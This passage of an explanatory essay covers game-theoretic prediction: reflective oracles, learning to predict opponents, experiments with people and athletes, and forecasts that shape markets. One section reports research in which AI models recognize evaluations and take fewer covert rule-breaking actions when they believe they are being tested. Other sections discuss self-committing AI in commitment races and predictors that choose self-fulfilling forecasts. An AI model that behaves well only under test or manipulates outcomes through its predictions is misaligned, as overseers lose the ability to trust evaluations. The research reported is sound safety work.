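The test program returns 1 with probability (2/3 − 0 + 1)/2, or 5/6, if Moriarty has gone to Dover, and with probability (0 − 1 + 1)/2, or 0, if he has stopped at Canterbury. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *d*, the test program therefore returns 1 with probability 5*d*/6, which is more than one half exactly when *d* is more than 0.6. Holmes's program only has to query the oracle about whether this probability is more than one half.

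This recipe treats Moriarty as part of the world that the test program describes, like the railway timetable. It was designed this way because classical game theory requires a list of the players at the start, and a machine in the real world has no such list. The recipe also avoids the endless loop of two programs running each other, because each man's program makes one query and stops.

The oracle can handle a jump that would leave a pollster with no correct forecast. Holmes's best reply jumps from Dover to Canterbury as Moriarty's chance of going to Dover passes 0.6, much as the vote jumped in the election with no correct poll. Brouwer's theorem does not allow jumps, but Fallenstein and colleagues used a more general theorem that does, if every value between the two sides is permitted at the point of the jump. Holmes meets this condition because at exactly 0.6 he is indifferent between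 the stations, so any odds are a best reply. In the election, the vote could not take the values in between, so a reflective oracle would not have helped that pollster.

### What the oracle costs

No program can calculate, to within one third, the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question. If one could, a contrary program could use the same calculation to predict the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite. Because the contrary program would not use the oracle's random answers, it would always return the same result, so the oracle's answer about it would have to be a definite yes or a definite no. An estimate within one third is enough to tell these apart, so the contrary program would do the opposite of what the oracle correctly predicts, which is impossible.

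*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) showed that a program can nevertheless approach a reflective oracle. The program lists all possible questions and works in stages. At stage *k* it writes down provisional answers to the first *k* questions, runs each program they mention for *k* steps, and checks that no result so far contradicts the answers. If the answers pass, it refines them at the next stage. If no refinement passes, it goes back and tries other answers. Every wrong path eventually fails, so the answer to any given question approaches a final value. But an observer can't tell how close the answer is to that value, so Holmes would not know when to stop waiting and decide whether to get off the train.

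Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents that use the oracle also need unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Reflective oracles therefore solve the part of Emmy's problem that comes from agents reasoning about one another, but not the part that comes from her being smaller than the world.

Another problem is that several sets of answers can be consistent. Suppose Holmes and Watson want to meet. Each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely than not to get off at Canterbury, then goes where the other is more likely to be. An oracle that always answers yes to both is consistent, and so is one that always answers no. An oracle that tosses a separate coin for each of them is also consistent, but then they meet only half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for every equilibrium of such a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it.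 The definition of a reflective oracle does not favour those under which the two friends always meet. The oracle thus has the same role as the shared rule in Canning's restrictions, which the players' rationality does not supply.

Holmes and Watson must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found it hard to see what could justify this assumption, although their own results depend on it. They suggested that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind. Two friends who have always met at Canterbury plausibly share a culture, but this is much less plausible for Holmes and Moriarty, or for AI systems that rival companies have trained separately.

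### Learning to predict an equal

Holmes gets the right odds from the oracle immediately, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players have to learn them from experience. To do that, they need a "grain of truth", meaning that their initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies their opponents actually use.

Leike and colleagues give a small example in which both players' beliefs can contain a grain of truth. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players repeat the game forever and consider only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any belief about such opponents is another strategy of the same type, and the players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. If they also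 consider tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider.

Adding the missing best reply does not repair the list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the addition changes what the opponent expects and therefore the opponent's best reply, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding that reply changes the first player's best reply in turn. The players need a list that already contains the best replies to beliefs about it, which is another kind of fixed point.

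Leike and colleagues found such a list in the strategies that programs can follow if they may consult a single reflective oracle. It includes every computable strategy. A player's belief is a weighted average over everything on the list, and a program with the oracle can compute the belief's predictions. To find a best reply, the program queries the oracle about which of two actions has the higher value. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and both actions are equally good. An ordinary program would run forever trying to determine which of two equal values is higher.

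This is consistent with Nachbar's theorem. The list includes trivial variants of its strategies, as the theorem requires, but it breaks another of the theorem's conditions. For every strategy on the list that randomizes, the list must also contain a definite strategy that only makes moves the randomizing one has a reasonable chance of making. One strategy on the oracle's list asks the oracle on day *t* what the *t*-th program on the list would do, and does the opposite. Every definite strategy on the list comes from some program, so on at least one day it makes a move that this strategy never makes.

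The answer to Foster and Young's theorem is more limited. The theorem assumes payoffs drawn from a continuous range, which almost surely rules out exact ties, so Anna never has a reason to toss a coin. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players have payoffs a program can compute, and that there are only countably many of these, so each can have a positive probability. Exact ties are then possible, and the oracle can produce them because it settles the predictions of programs that would otherwise never finish. But this requires the oracle to balance Anna's beliefs to infinitely many decimal places, and if her taste for ice cream were even slightly outside what the theory allows for, Foster and Young's argument would apply again.

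Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, also corrected the 2016 work, which they said "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem because it concentrated on players who don't know what game they are playing and who use a different method of choosing. The 2025 paper proves that if the game is known and repeats forever, players who make best replies to their beliefs about the oracle's list come to play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. In the coin game, players who care little about the future end up tossing their coins without being told to.

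Players who don't know the game can get stuck even with a grain of truth. In an example adapted from Leike and colleagues, Anna repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Ben always shows heads, so she wins two days out of three. Both could easily do better, but each starts out nearly certain that they would never win again if they changed their habit. Neither ever tries a change, so neither finds out that this is false. Their play is not a Nash equilibrium, but it is close to an equilibrium in Hayek's sense, because each correctly expects what the other will do and is mistaken only about things they will never discover, like the turnip farmer who doesn't know there is oil under his field.

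Players can avoid this by experimenting. In Thompson sampling, a player picks a hypothesis at random, with a chance equal to its current probability, acts for a while as though it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that if players do this over the oracle's list, the probability that they play almost best replies to each other approaches one in any game that a program can compute. The players may still do badly. Leike notes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that two such players will not necessarily learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

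Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed agents that predict their own future actions as well as everything around them, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose that in a single prisoner's dilemma both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If an agent assigns probability *q* to the other player making the same choice as it does, it expects 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from defecting. Cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two identical copies would therefore cooperate, although the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

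Whether such cooperation is rational is an old dispute. Someone who counts only the effects of a choice will object that cooperating does not make the other player cooperate, so defecting gains more whatever the other does. Fallenstein and colleagues built their agents on that view, which is why their agents reach Nash equilibria. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents, given a grain of truth, come close to a state in which each makes a best reply to its beliefs about how alike the players are. Those beliefs may be mistaken, and reaching an equilibrium that reflects the players' true similarity requires further conditions. To secure the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues replace the reflective oracle with a "Reflective Universal Inductor", a predictor that can reason about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that one exists, but as with a shared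 oracle, the agents must all have the same very special predictor.

### Foresight as a handicap

The agents discussed so far have equal foresight. Morgenstern considered unequal ones when he suggested that the weaker mind would surrender at Victoria Station. His suggestion is nearly right for the train chase if Moriarty can foresee the result of Holmes's random draw, but it fails in games where both players have something to lose.

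Suppose Anna and Ben are driving straight at each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The first number in each pair is Anna's payoff.

| | Ben swerves | Ben drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Anna swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Anna drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If neither player can foresee the other's choice, one equilibrium is for each to swerve 90% of the time. A player who swerves then averages −0.1, as does one who drives on (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10). They crash in 1% of encounters.

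Suppose Ben can foresee what Anna will do, but she doesn't know this and keeps to her odds. He drives on when she is going to swerve and swerves when she isn't, so his average payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If Anna learns of his ability, she will always drive on, because she knows he will foresee it and swerve. Ben's payoff then falls to −1, so his foresight hurts him once she knows about it.

Ben can protect himself by committing to drive on before he looks at what Anna will do, provided she finds out in time. But Anna can do the same, so each has a reason to commit before the other does, with little thought and little information. In a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that such races could end in disaster if advanced AI systems enter them. Software seems well suited to these races, because a program that can rewrite itself can remove its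 own ability to back down, and others may be able to check that it has.

How dangerous the race is depends on what the players know about each other. Suppose an uncommitted player can see whether the other has committed, and two uncommitted players fall back on the odds above. If Anna thinks Ben has committed with probability *q*, committing gives her 1 − 11*q* on average and waiting gives her −0.1 − 0.9*q*, so she should commit only if *q* is below about 11%. In equilibrium, each commits about 11% of the time, and both commit in about 1.2% of encounters. The race is then itself a game of chicken, not much deadlier than the original. But if each believes the other always looks before committing, each puts *q* near zero, both commit, and they crash for certain. So Kokotajlo's worry is strongest for agents that commit before they have thought about how the other reasons, and the race gives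 them a reason to do that.

A shared reflective oracle would remove the race because it answers both players at once, so neither can move first. The oracle would still have to select an equilibrium, and in two of this game's three equilibria one player always gives way.

### Predictors that can choose which forecast comes true

A predictor that publishes its forecasts may have more power than the people it predicts. In the election with a strong bandwagon effect, a published poll of 0%, 25% or 100% would have proved correct, so the pollster could choose the winner. Safety researchers ask what happens if the pollster is an AI system trained to be accurate.

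Suppose that 1,000 people vote independently, and that the system's score depends on how close its published poll comes to the result. If it publishes 25%, each person has a 25% chance of voting for the candidate, and the total typically misses the forecast by about 14 votes. If it publishes 0% or 100%, the vote is unanimous and there is no error. The score therefore favours a landslide in either direction. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company builds a machine that predicts everything, and the characters begin to worry that it will favour forecasts that make themselves true and make the world easier to predict.

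Whether a real system would behave like this depends partly on how its developers train it. If they repeatedly refit it to the latest results, the training never compares the futures that different forecasts would cause, though the system could still drift to a landslide, as repeated polls did in that election. If they instead try out many forecasting rules, publish each one's forecasts and keep the most accurate rule, they select for the effect that the characters in the story fear. The electorate may end up unanimous either way, but if there were several stable outcomes, only the second procedure would reliably find the most predictable one.

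Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two safer designs for oracles in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions, and is unrelated to a reflective oracle. In their "counterfactual" design, a chance event occasionally hides the system's answer from everyone. The developers score the system only on those occasions, by comparing the hidden answer with what happened. Answers that people read earn no score, so training gives the system no reason to influence its readers. It scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

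The counterfactual system's answer is Grunberg and Modigliani's private prediction, and it has the same drawback. In the wheat market the system would answer 90, which would become wrong once farmers read and believed it. The design suits Merton's bank much better. A system scored on its published forecasts could be right by predicting a run and thereby causing it. The counterfactual system would report that the sound bank survives if nobody hears a forecast, and publishing this would do no harm. However, the developers would collect evidence slowly, because if they hide one answer in a hundred, they can score only that one.

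In the other design, the system can choose only from a short list of answers that people wrote beforehand. It may still pick a self-fulfilling one, but it cannot invent a message that would persuade its readers to do something nobody had considered. How safe this is depends on the list, since a pollster restricted to 0%, 25% and 100% could still decide the election.

### Influence or rediscovery

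The reference lists of *Embedded Agency*, *Reflective Oracles* and the 2016 paper on the grain of truth contain no work by Morgenstern, Simon, Grunberg or Modigliani. Game theory nevertheless provides a documented connection on the problem of predicting an opponent. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein and colleagues quote a long passage from Binmore's 1987 article on players as machines, which Koppl and Rosser also used for their paper on Holmes and Moriarty. In the grain of truth paper, Leike and colleagues cite Kalai and Lehrer, Nachbar, and Foster and Young. All of them work with game theory, which Morgenstern helped to found because of the train chase between Holmes and Moriarty.

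Wyeth and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book for its theory of expected utility. To illustrate the endless chain of guesses, they use a scene from William Goldman's *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley would expect him to think. They point out that this has the same structure as matching pennies. Holmes and Moriarty's train chase also has that structure, apart from its uneven payoffs, though Wyeth and colleagues probably didn't have it in mind.

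AI safety researchers appear to have rediscovered the problem of published predictions independently. Demski and Garrabrant's road map example is a simple case of the problem Morgenstern described for economic forecasts in 1928, and they cite nobody for it. The closest work in their reference list is a 1975 article on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, known for the rule that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that consistent answers exist, the same general method that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had used in 1954. But they took their theorem from a 1952 paper by the mathematician Ky Fan, and such theorems had been standard in game theory for decades.

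Safety researchers could easily have come across the puzzle on their own, and they had little to gain from hiding any influence from the older work. Still, a missing reference doesn't rule out that somebody mentioned that work in conversation, and Demski's story, being fiction, has no bibliography to check. Perdomo, working on machine learning, did explicitly build on the 1954 proofs in 2025.

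## Experiments with people and language models that predict an opponent

Morgenstern thought that in practice people soon stop guessing about each other's guesses. The train story is a poor test of this because Holmes can choose between only two stations, so if he gets off at Canterbury he may have reasoned two steps ahead or six. To count the steps, an experimenter needs a game in which each further step leads to a different choice.

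### How many steps people take

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play such a game. Each player writes down a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a fixed multiple *p* of the group's average wins. Everyone knows *p* in advance. The prize was 20 marks, about 13 dollars, split between any tied players.

Suppose *p* is two thirds. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and should choose about 33. If she expects the others to reason this way too, she should choose about 22, and one more step gives about 15. The steps can continue without end, and the numbers approach 0, which is the only equilibrium.

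| | *p* = ½ | *p* = ⅔ |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 48 | 67 |
| Choice after one step from 50 | 25 | 33.3 |
| Choice after two steps | 12.5 | 22.2 |
| Choice after three steps | 6.3 | 14.8 |
| Average first choice | 27.1 | 36.7 |
| Number that would have won, over all groups | about 13.5 | about 24.5 |

Nobody chose 0 in the first round. Almost half of the choices were close to one or two steps of reasoning, and only 6–10% were at three or more. So Morgenstern was right about this game, at least for first-time players.

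Stopping early was also sensible, because the best choice was close to two steps and a player who followed the reasoning to its end and chose 0 would have lost. Someone who writes 22 may be unable to think further, or may have seen the whole chain and judged correctly that the others had not. Her number shows how many steps she expects other people to take, and gives only a lower limit on how many she can take herself.

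The count also depends on where the chain starts. A player might begin by ruling out numbers that can never be the best choice. If *p* is one half, the target can't exceed 50, so nobody should choose more than 50. If everyone knows this, nobody should choose more than 25, and so on. A choice of 25 could therefore count as one step from 50 or two from 100. Nagel could tell the two starting points apart with *p* = ⅔, because the steps from 100 are about 67, 44 and 30, while those from 50 are about 33, 22 and 15. Choices in those groups clustered around the steps from 50. They did the same in a third version with *p* = 4/3 and 51 players, where this way of ruling out numbers doesn't work. She concluded that most players had not started from 100.

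Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. When *p* was below 1, players lowered their number in 298 of 345 cases. By the fourth round, more than half of the players with *p* = ½ wrote a number below 1, though only three of the 48 wrote 0. Players got closer to equilibrium because they started from a lower number each time, rather than because they had learned to think further ahead. When Nagel counted steps from the previous round's average, the most common number of steps was still two.

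Nagel's figures leave some doubt about whether players reasoned more deeply over time. Between the second and fourth rounds, the share of choices at three or more steps rose from 29% to 44% with *p* = ½, and from 19% to 33% with *p* = ⅔. By then the steps were so close together that choosing a slightly different number could change how many steps a player was counted as taking, so the rise may not mean much. Nagel preferred a simpler explanation, in which players who had aimed too high relative to the last average aimed lower the next time, and those who had aimed too low aimed higher. This fits 73% of the changes after a round in which the player won nothing, and it doesn't require players to predict each other.

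People also go further along the chain when stopping early costs them more money. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had 50 students play a game in pairs. Each player names an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named the higher amount also pays the other a penalty. The best reply is to name one cent less than the other person, so the chain runs from 300 down to 180. With a penalty of 180 cents, nearly 80% of the students named 180. With a penalty of 5 cents, about as many named 300, although the equilibrium is still 180.

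With the small penalty, a student who expects her partner to name 300 gains only 4 cents by naming 299. With the large penalty, naming 180 guarantees her at least 180 cents, while naming 300 could leave her with nothing. She could therefore choose the equilibrium out of caution, without following any of the 120 steps, and her choice in the experiment would look the same as that of someone who did follow them.

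### The coin game with unequal prizes

Conan Doyle's ending would be easy to explain if Holmes and Moriarty reasoned like Nagel's players. With the 1944 payoffs, Moriarty goes to Dover if he expects Holmes to choose at random, and Holmes, thinking one step further, gets off at Canterbury.

Goeree and Holt tested Anna and Ben's coin game with different prizes. Twenty-five students played Anna's role and 25 played Ben's, and each student played each version once, against a stranger. In the first version, the winner gets 80 cents and the loser 40. The second and third versions change only Anna's prize when both show heads, to 320 cents in the second and 44 in the third.

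In equilibrium, Anna shows heads with the probability that makes Ben indifferent between heads and tails. Ben's prizes are the same in all three versions, so she should show heads half of the time in each. Only Ben should adjust, by showing heads less often when Anna's prize for two heads is large.

| Anna's prize if both show heads | Annas showing heads: predicted | Observed | Bens showing heads: predicted | Observed |
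|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The students in Anna's role chose according to their own prize, and most of those in Ben's role expected this. Goeree and Holt conclude that the equilibrium prediction holds only by coincidence, when the prizes are symmetric. They attribute the difference between predicted and actual choices to unequal prizes combined with imprecise reasoning about what the other player will do, and consider models with a limited number of reasoning steps a promising explanation.

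One step of reasoning by Anna and two by Ben are enough to reproduce the pattern. If Anna expects Ben to toss his coin, heads earns her 180 cents on average in the second version and tails earns 60, so she shows heads. If Ben expects this, he shows tails. In the third version, heads earns her 42 cents on average and tails earns 60, so she shows tails and he shows heads.

Anna's choices were also reasonable. In the second version, four of the 25 students playing Ben showed heads, so heads earned Anna 84.8 cents on average and tails 73.6. If one of those four had shown tails instead, tails would have been slightly better for all 25 Annas, at 75.2 cents against 73.6 for heads.

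In the second version, Anna could guarantee herself an average of 75 cents, whatever Ben did, by showing heads one time in eight. Students in her role showed heads 96% of the time, far from both that cautious strategy and the equilibrium odds.

Practice reduces the gap but does not remove it. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Jack Ochs in which players in a similar position still favoured the better-paid choice after as many as 50 rounds. When Goeree and Holt repeated their own three games for ten rounds, the results were weaker but in the same direction.

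Each student chose only once in each version, so the experiment can't show whether anybody chose at random. A figure of 48% could come from 25 students who all chose at random, or from 12 who were certain to choose heads and 13 who were certain to choose tails.

### Tennis serves

Professional athletes have far more practice and far more at stake than students in a laboratory. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, studied first serves in tennis, where the server aims to the opponent's left or right and the opponent has to anticipate which. They watched recordings of ten long matches between top men from 1974 to 1997, eight of them tournament finals, and counted 3,026 first serves to the left or right.

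The equilibrium odds of serving to each side can't be calculated from recordings of matches, because recordings don't show which side the receiver was expecting. But if both players use those odds, the server should win the point equally often whichever side he serves to. Otherwise he could win more points by serving to the more successful side more often.

Walker and Wooders illustrate this with invented chances of winning the point:

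| | Receiver expects left | Receiver expects right |
|---|---|---|
| Server aims left | 58% | 79% |
| Server aims right | 73% | 49% |

If the receiver expects left two thirds of the time, the server wins 65% of points whether serving left or right. If the receiver expects each side equally often, the server wins 68.5% of points when serving left and 61% when serving right.

In the real matches, servers won 64% of points after serving left and 65% after serving right. Walker and Wooders also tested each server separately on each half of the court, which gave 40 cases. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one of them, fewer than the two expected by chance.

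For comparison, they ran the same test on data from a laboratory card game designed by Barry O'Neill, in which 25 pairs of people played each other 105 times for a nickel a round. Ten of the 50 players had significantly unequal success rates, while chance would produce two or three. Walker and Wooders suggest that professionals do better because they have spent years learning a game with simple rules, and because opponents punish their mistakes.

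The tennis players did fail a second test, because they switched sides more often than they would have if they had chosen at random. People who try to produce random sequences usually make this mistake. A receiver who noticed it could gain a small advantage by expecting a switch.

### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in football is closer to the train chase, because each player makes one choice and the result follows at once. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper must choose a side before he can see where it is heading. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Spain, Italy and England.

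Kickers have a natural side, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right. Unlike a tennis receiver, a goalkeeper visibly commits himself, so Palacios-Huerta could measure how often each combination led to a goal:

| | Goalkeeper chooses the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper chooses the kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker chooses his weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kicker chooses his natural side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

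The equilibrium odds follow the same way as those for Holmes and Moriarty. Kickers should choose their weaker side 38.5% of the time and did so 40.0% of the time. Goalkeepers should choose that side 42.0% of the time and did so 42.3% of the time. This is the closest agreement with the theory in any of these studies.

Palacios-Huerta then looked at the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had taken part in at least 30 penalties each. Success rates on the two sides differed significantly for three of the 42 players, about as many as chance would produce. Unlike the tennis players, the footballers didn't switch sides too often. He points out that professionals keep records of their opponents' habits and can see nearly every penalty on television.

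These tests are weak for any single player. One kicker scored on 93% of his kicks to the weaker side and 69% to the natural side, but with only 40 kicks the difference was not significant at the 5% level. The comparison of predicted and actual odds pools all kickers, so individuals could favour one side too much without being detected, as long as others favour the opposite side.

### Whether professionals really play the odds

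Tests with more data give more mixed results. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, analyzed nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 tennis matches. Men's success rates were very close to the theory's predictions, and women's were somewhat less close. Higher-ranked players came closer than lower-ranked ones, which supports the idea that experience matters, although a ranking also reflects talent.

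*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) criticizes the original study for its small samples. In 29 of the 40 cases that Walker and Wooders tested, the two success rates differed by five percentage points or more, but there were too few serves for most of these differences to be statistically significant. It also questions their assumption that every point is the same game. In the 1980 Wimbledon final, John McEnroe's serves from one side of the court were split almost equally overall between Björn Borg's forehand and backhand. But on the most important points he served mostly to the backhand, and late in the match Borg moved toward that side in anticipation.

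The 2025 article therefore separated important points from ordinary ones for ten of the best servers of 2010 to 2015. Across all points, their serves passed the usual test, but success rates were no longer equal once the points were separated. The players saved their best serves for the important points, which made them more predictable on those points.

This result damages the claim that players treat each point as a separate game, but it doesn't prove that they play badly. An opponent gets used to a serve the more he sees it, so it may be best to save a good one. *Minimax Under Pressure* acknowledges this possibility and notes that nobody can test it without knowing how quickly serves lose their effect.

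Contrary evidence comes from baseball and American football, where *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (Kovash and Levitt, 2009) reports that professionals depart from the equilibrium odds.

Another question is whether the skill transfers to unfamiliar games. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, had professional footballers play a card version of the penalty kick and O'Neill's game in a laboratory. They concluded that the players' skill carried over, which Wooders later disputed. If Wooders is right, goalkeepers have learned about penalties rather than prediction in general, and we should not expect them to do better than Moriarty at predicting whether Holmes will go on to Dover.

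Foster and Young showed for the coin game that long-run frequencies can match the equilibrium although neither player is randomizing. Even if a goalkeeper's dives matched the equilibrium odds perfectly, his record would not show whether he could have stated the kicker's odds beforehand.

### Language models as players

A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. That collection probably includes the textbook solutions to famous games, which complicates any experiment that uses them. A model that shows heads half of the time in matching pennies may be predicting its opponent or repeating the solution from its training text.

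Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, found that models did well on well-known games but much worse on slightly altered versions. They did better when they could write and run code.

Alekseenko and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had language models play Nagel's guessing game against various kinds of opponents. Most models chose lower numbers than people do, and they adjusted their choices to how sophisticated their opponents were. But they failed in the two-player version, where players don't need to predict each other. With two players and *p* below 1, the target is always below the midpoint between the two numbers, so the lower number wins and 0 can never lose. A model that misses this has probably recognized the well-known game without working out how the two-player version differs.

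A player can also predict an opponent's move but fail to act on the prediction. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different options. When its partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 failed to follow the pattern, although it could predict the partner's next move when asked. It played better when asked to predict that move before choosing its own. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may not have this weakness.

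Models can also predict themselves to some extent. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how they would respond in imagined situations. A model predicted its own responses better than a second model trained on examples of the first one's behaviour. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on harder ones. This is some evidence that a model has information about itself that an outside predictor lacks. Scriven's contrary man would need such information to work out what the predictor expects and do something else.

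### Tests that a model recognizes

Developers test AI models to predict how they will behave after release. A model that can tell it is being tested can behave well during the test and differently afterwards, in which case the prediction will be wrong. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models distinguished tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people.

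In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions fell sharply. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this belief and more common when they weakened it. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognizing the tests. Later that year, Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test made it misbehave somewhat more often.

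A tester might try to correct for this as a pollster corrects for voters' reactions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, recognizes 80% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. The tests will show misbehaviour in only 2% of cases. A tester who knew the recognition rate could divide 2% by the 20% of tests that the model doesn't recognize and recover the true figure of 10%.

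The correction works only if the tests that the model fails to recognize are typical of real tasks. They may well be the easy or harmless ones, because a serious temptation in an artificial setting makes a test easier to recognize. The tester also has to estimate the 80%, and counting how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning gives too low a figure if it sometimes recognizes one without writing so. If developers train the model on the tests it failed, it may learn to behave well or to recognize tests better, and either would lower the measured rate of misbehaviour.

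## Experiments and field studies of published predictions

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon assumed in 1954 that a published forecast can change the outcome it forecasts. They proved that a correct public prediction still exists if people's reactions are continuous and the outcome is bounded, but they didn't claim that anyone would find it without knowing the reaction function. Later experiments and field studies give evidence on how strongly predictions change outcomes and whether people find the correct prediction. These studies can less easily show whether a correct prediction exists, because the failure of one forecast doesn't show that every other forecast would have failed.

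### Markets in which forecasts set the price

In February 2003, economists at the University of Amsterdam paid 78 people, mostly students, to forecast prices in thirteen artificial markets (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*). Each market had six participants and ran for 50 rounds. In every round each participant forecast the next price, and a formula calculated the actual price from the average of the six forecasts and added a small random disturbance. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but neither the formula nor one another's forecasts. A perfect forecast earned half a euro.

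In six markets a higher average forecast lowered the price, as with wheat, where farmers who expect a high price sow more. In the other seven it raised the price, as with shares that people buy because they expect them to go up. If *F* is the average forecast, the formulas without the disturbance are

price = (20/21)(123 − *F*) in the wheat-type markets, and

price = (20/21)(*F* + 3) in the share-type markets.

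Both are reaction functions with a single fixed point, at 60, so a correct prediction exists by design. The experiment tests whether people reach it. The slopes are −20/21 and 20/21, so both markets meet the stability condition by the same narrow margin. If everyone always expected the last price to continue, the price in each market would halve its distance from 60 about every 14 rounds.

Real participants behaved differently in the two types of market. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) report in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* that prices in the wheat-type markets converged quickly to equilibrium. Prices swung widely in the first few rounds, but in most groups the swings died out well before the tenth. In the share-type markets, participants agreed with one another almost at once, but on a wrong price. In the example group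 in Hommes's *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (2013), participants settled on about 30 within two or three rounds, and the price then swung slowly around 60.

The payment rule helps explain the difference. Participants earned nothing for a forecast that missed by 7 or more, and the penalty for smaller errors grew with the square of the error.

| | Wheat-type market | Share-type market |
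|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 88.6 | 31.4 |
| Error of each forecast | 58.6 | 1.4 |
| Share of the full payment earned | 0% | 96% |
| Next forecast, if everyone moves halfway to the actual price | 59.3 | 30.7 |

The same mistake wipes out the earnings from a forecast in the wheat-type market but hardly reduces them in the share-type market. It is also much easier to correct in the wheat-type market, where moving halfway towards the last price takes the group nearly to 60 in one step. In the share-type market, the same adjustment barely moves the group. Participants there had little reason to think anything was wrong, and Heemeijer and colleagues found that almost everybody in both types of market earned close to the maximum. Hommes calls the share-type forecasts "almost self-fulfilling".

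Muth had set aside this case, in which individual errors are strongly correlated and so don't cancel. In the share-type markets, the errors were nearly identical.

Prices in these markets swung instead of moving slowly towards 60, because participants followed trends. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) estimates that participants in the share-type markets added, on average, about two thirds of the last price change to their forecasts, while those in the wheat-type markets ignored it. Trend-following alone can produce swings. If everyone in a share-type market expected the last change to repeat in full, the price would swing around 60 in cycles of about 28 rounds, each half the size of the one before. In a wheat-type market, the same rule would more than double the errors every round, so people would soon give it up.

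Hommes and a colleague modelled this with simulated participants who switch among four simple forecasting rules, choosing whichever has worked best recently. The model reproduces the prices in both types of market quite well. The four rules resemble ones that researchers had already estimated from people's forecasts, so the fit is weaker evidence for the model than a successful prediction would have been.

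Colasante, Alfarano and Camacho-Cuena (2018), in *The term structure of cross-sectional dispersion of expectations in a Learning-to-Forecast Experiment*, also found that the rational-expectations price is a good guide only in markets of the wheat type. But 50 rounds may be too few to judge the other markets. Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024), in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, ran markets for many more rounds, and prices eventually tended towards the equilibrium. Prices got closer to it when participants had little time to decide, because people in a hurry used simpler rules and followed trends less.

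So people can reach the correct prediction without knowing the reaction function, quickly if high forecasts push the price down and slowly if they push it up. Unlike the 1954 argument, the experiments have no forecaster whom everybody hears. If someone had told a share-type group to expect 60 and they had all believed it, the price would have been 60, but a group that had just seen a price of 31 might well not have believed it.

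### Language models in the same markets

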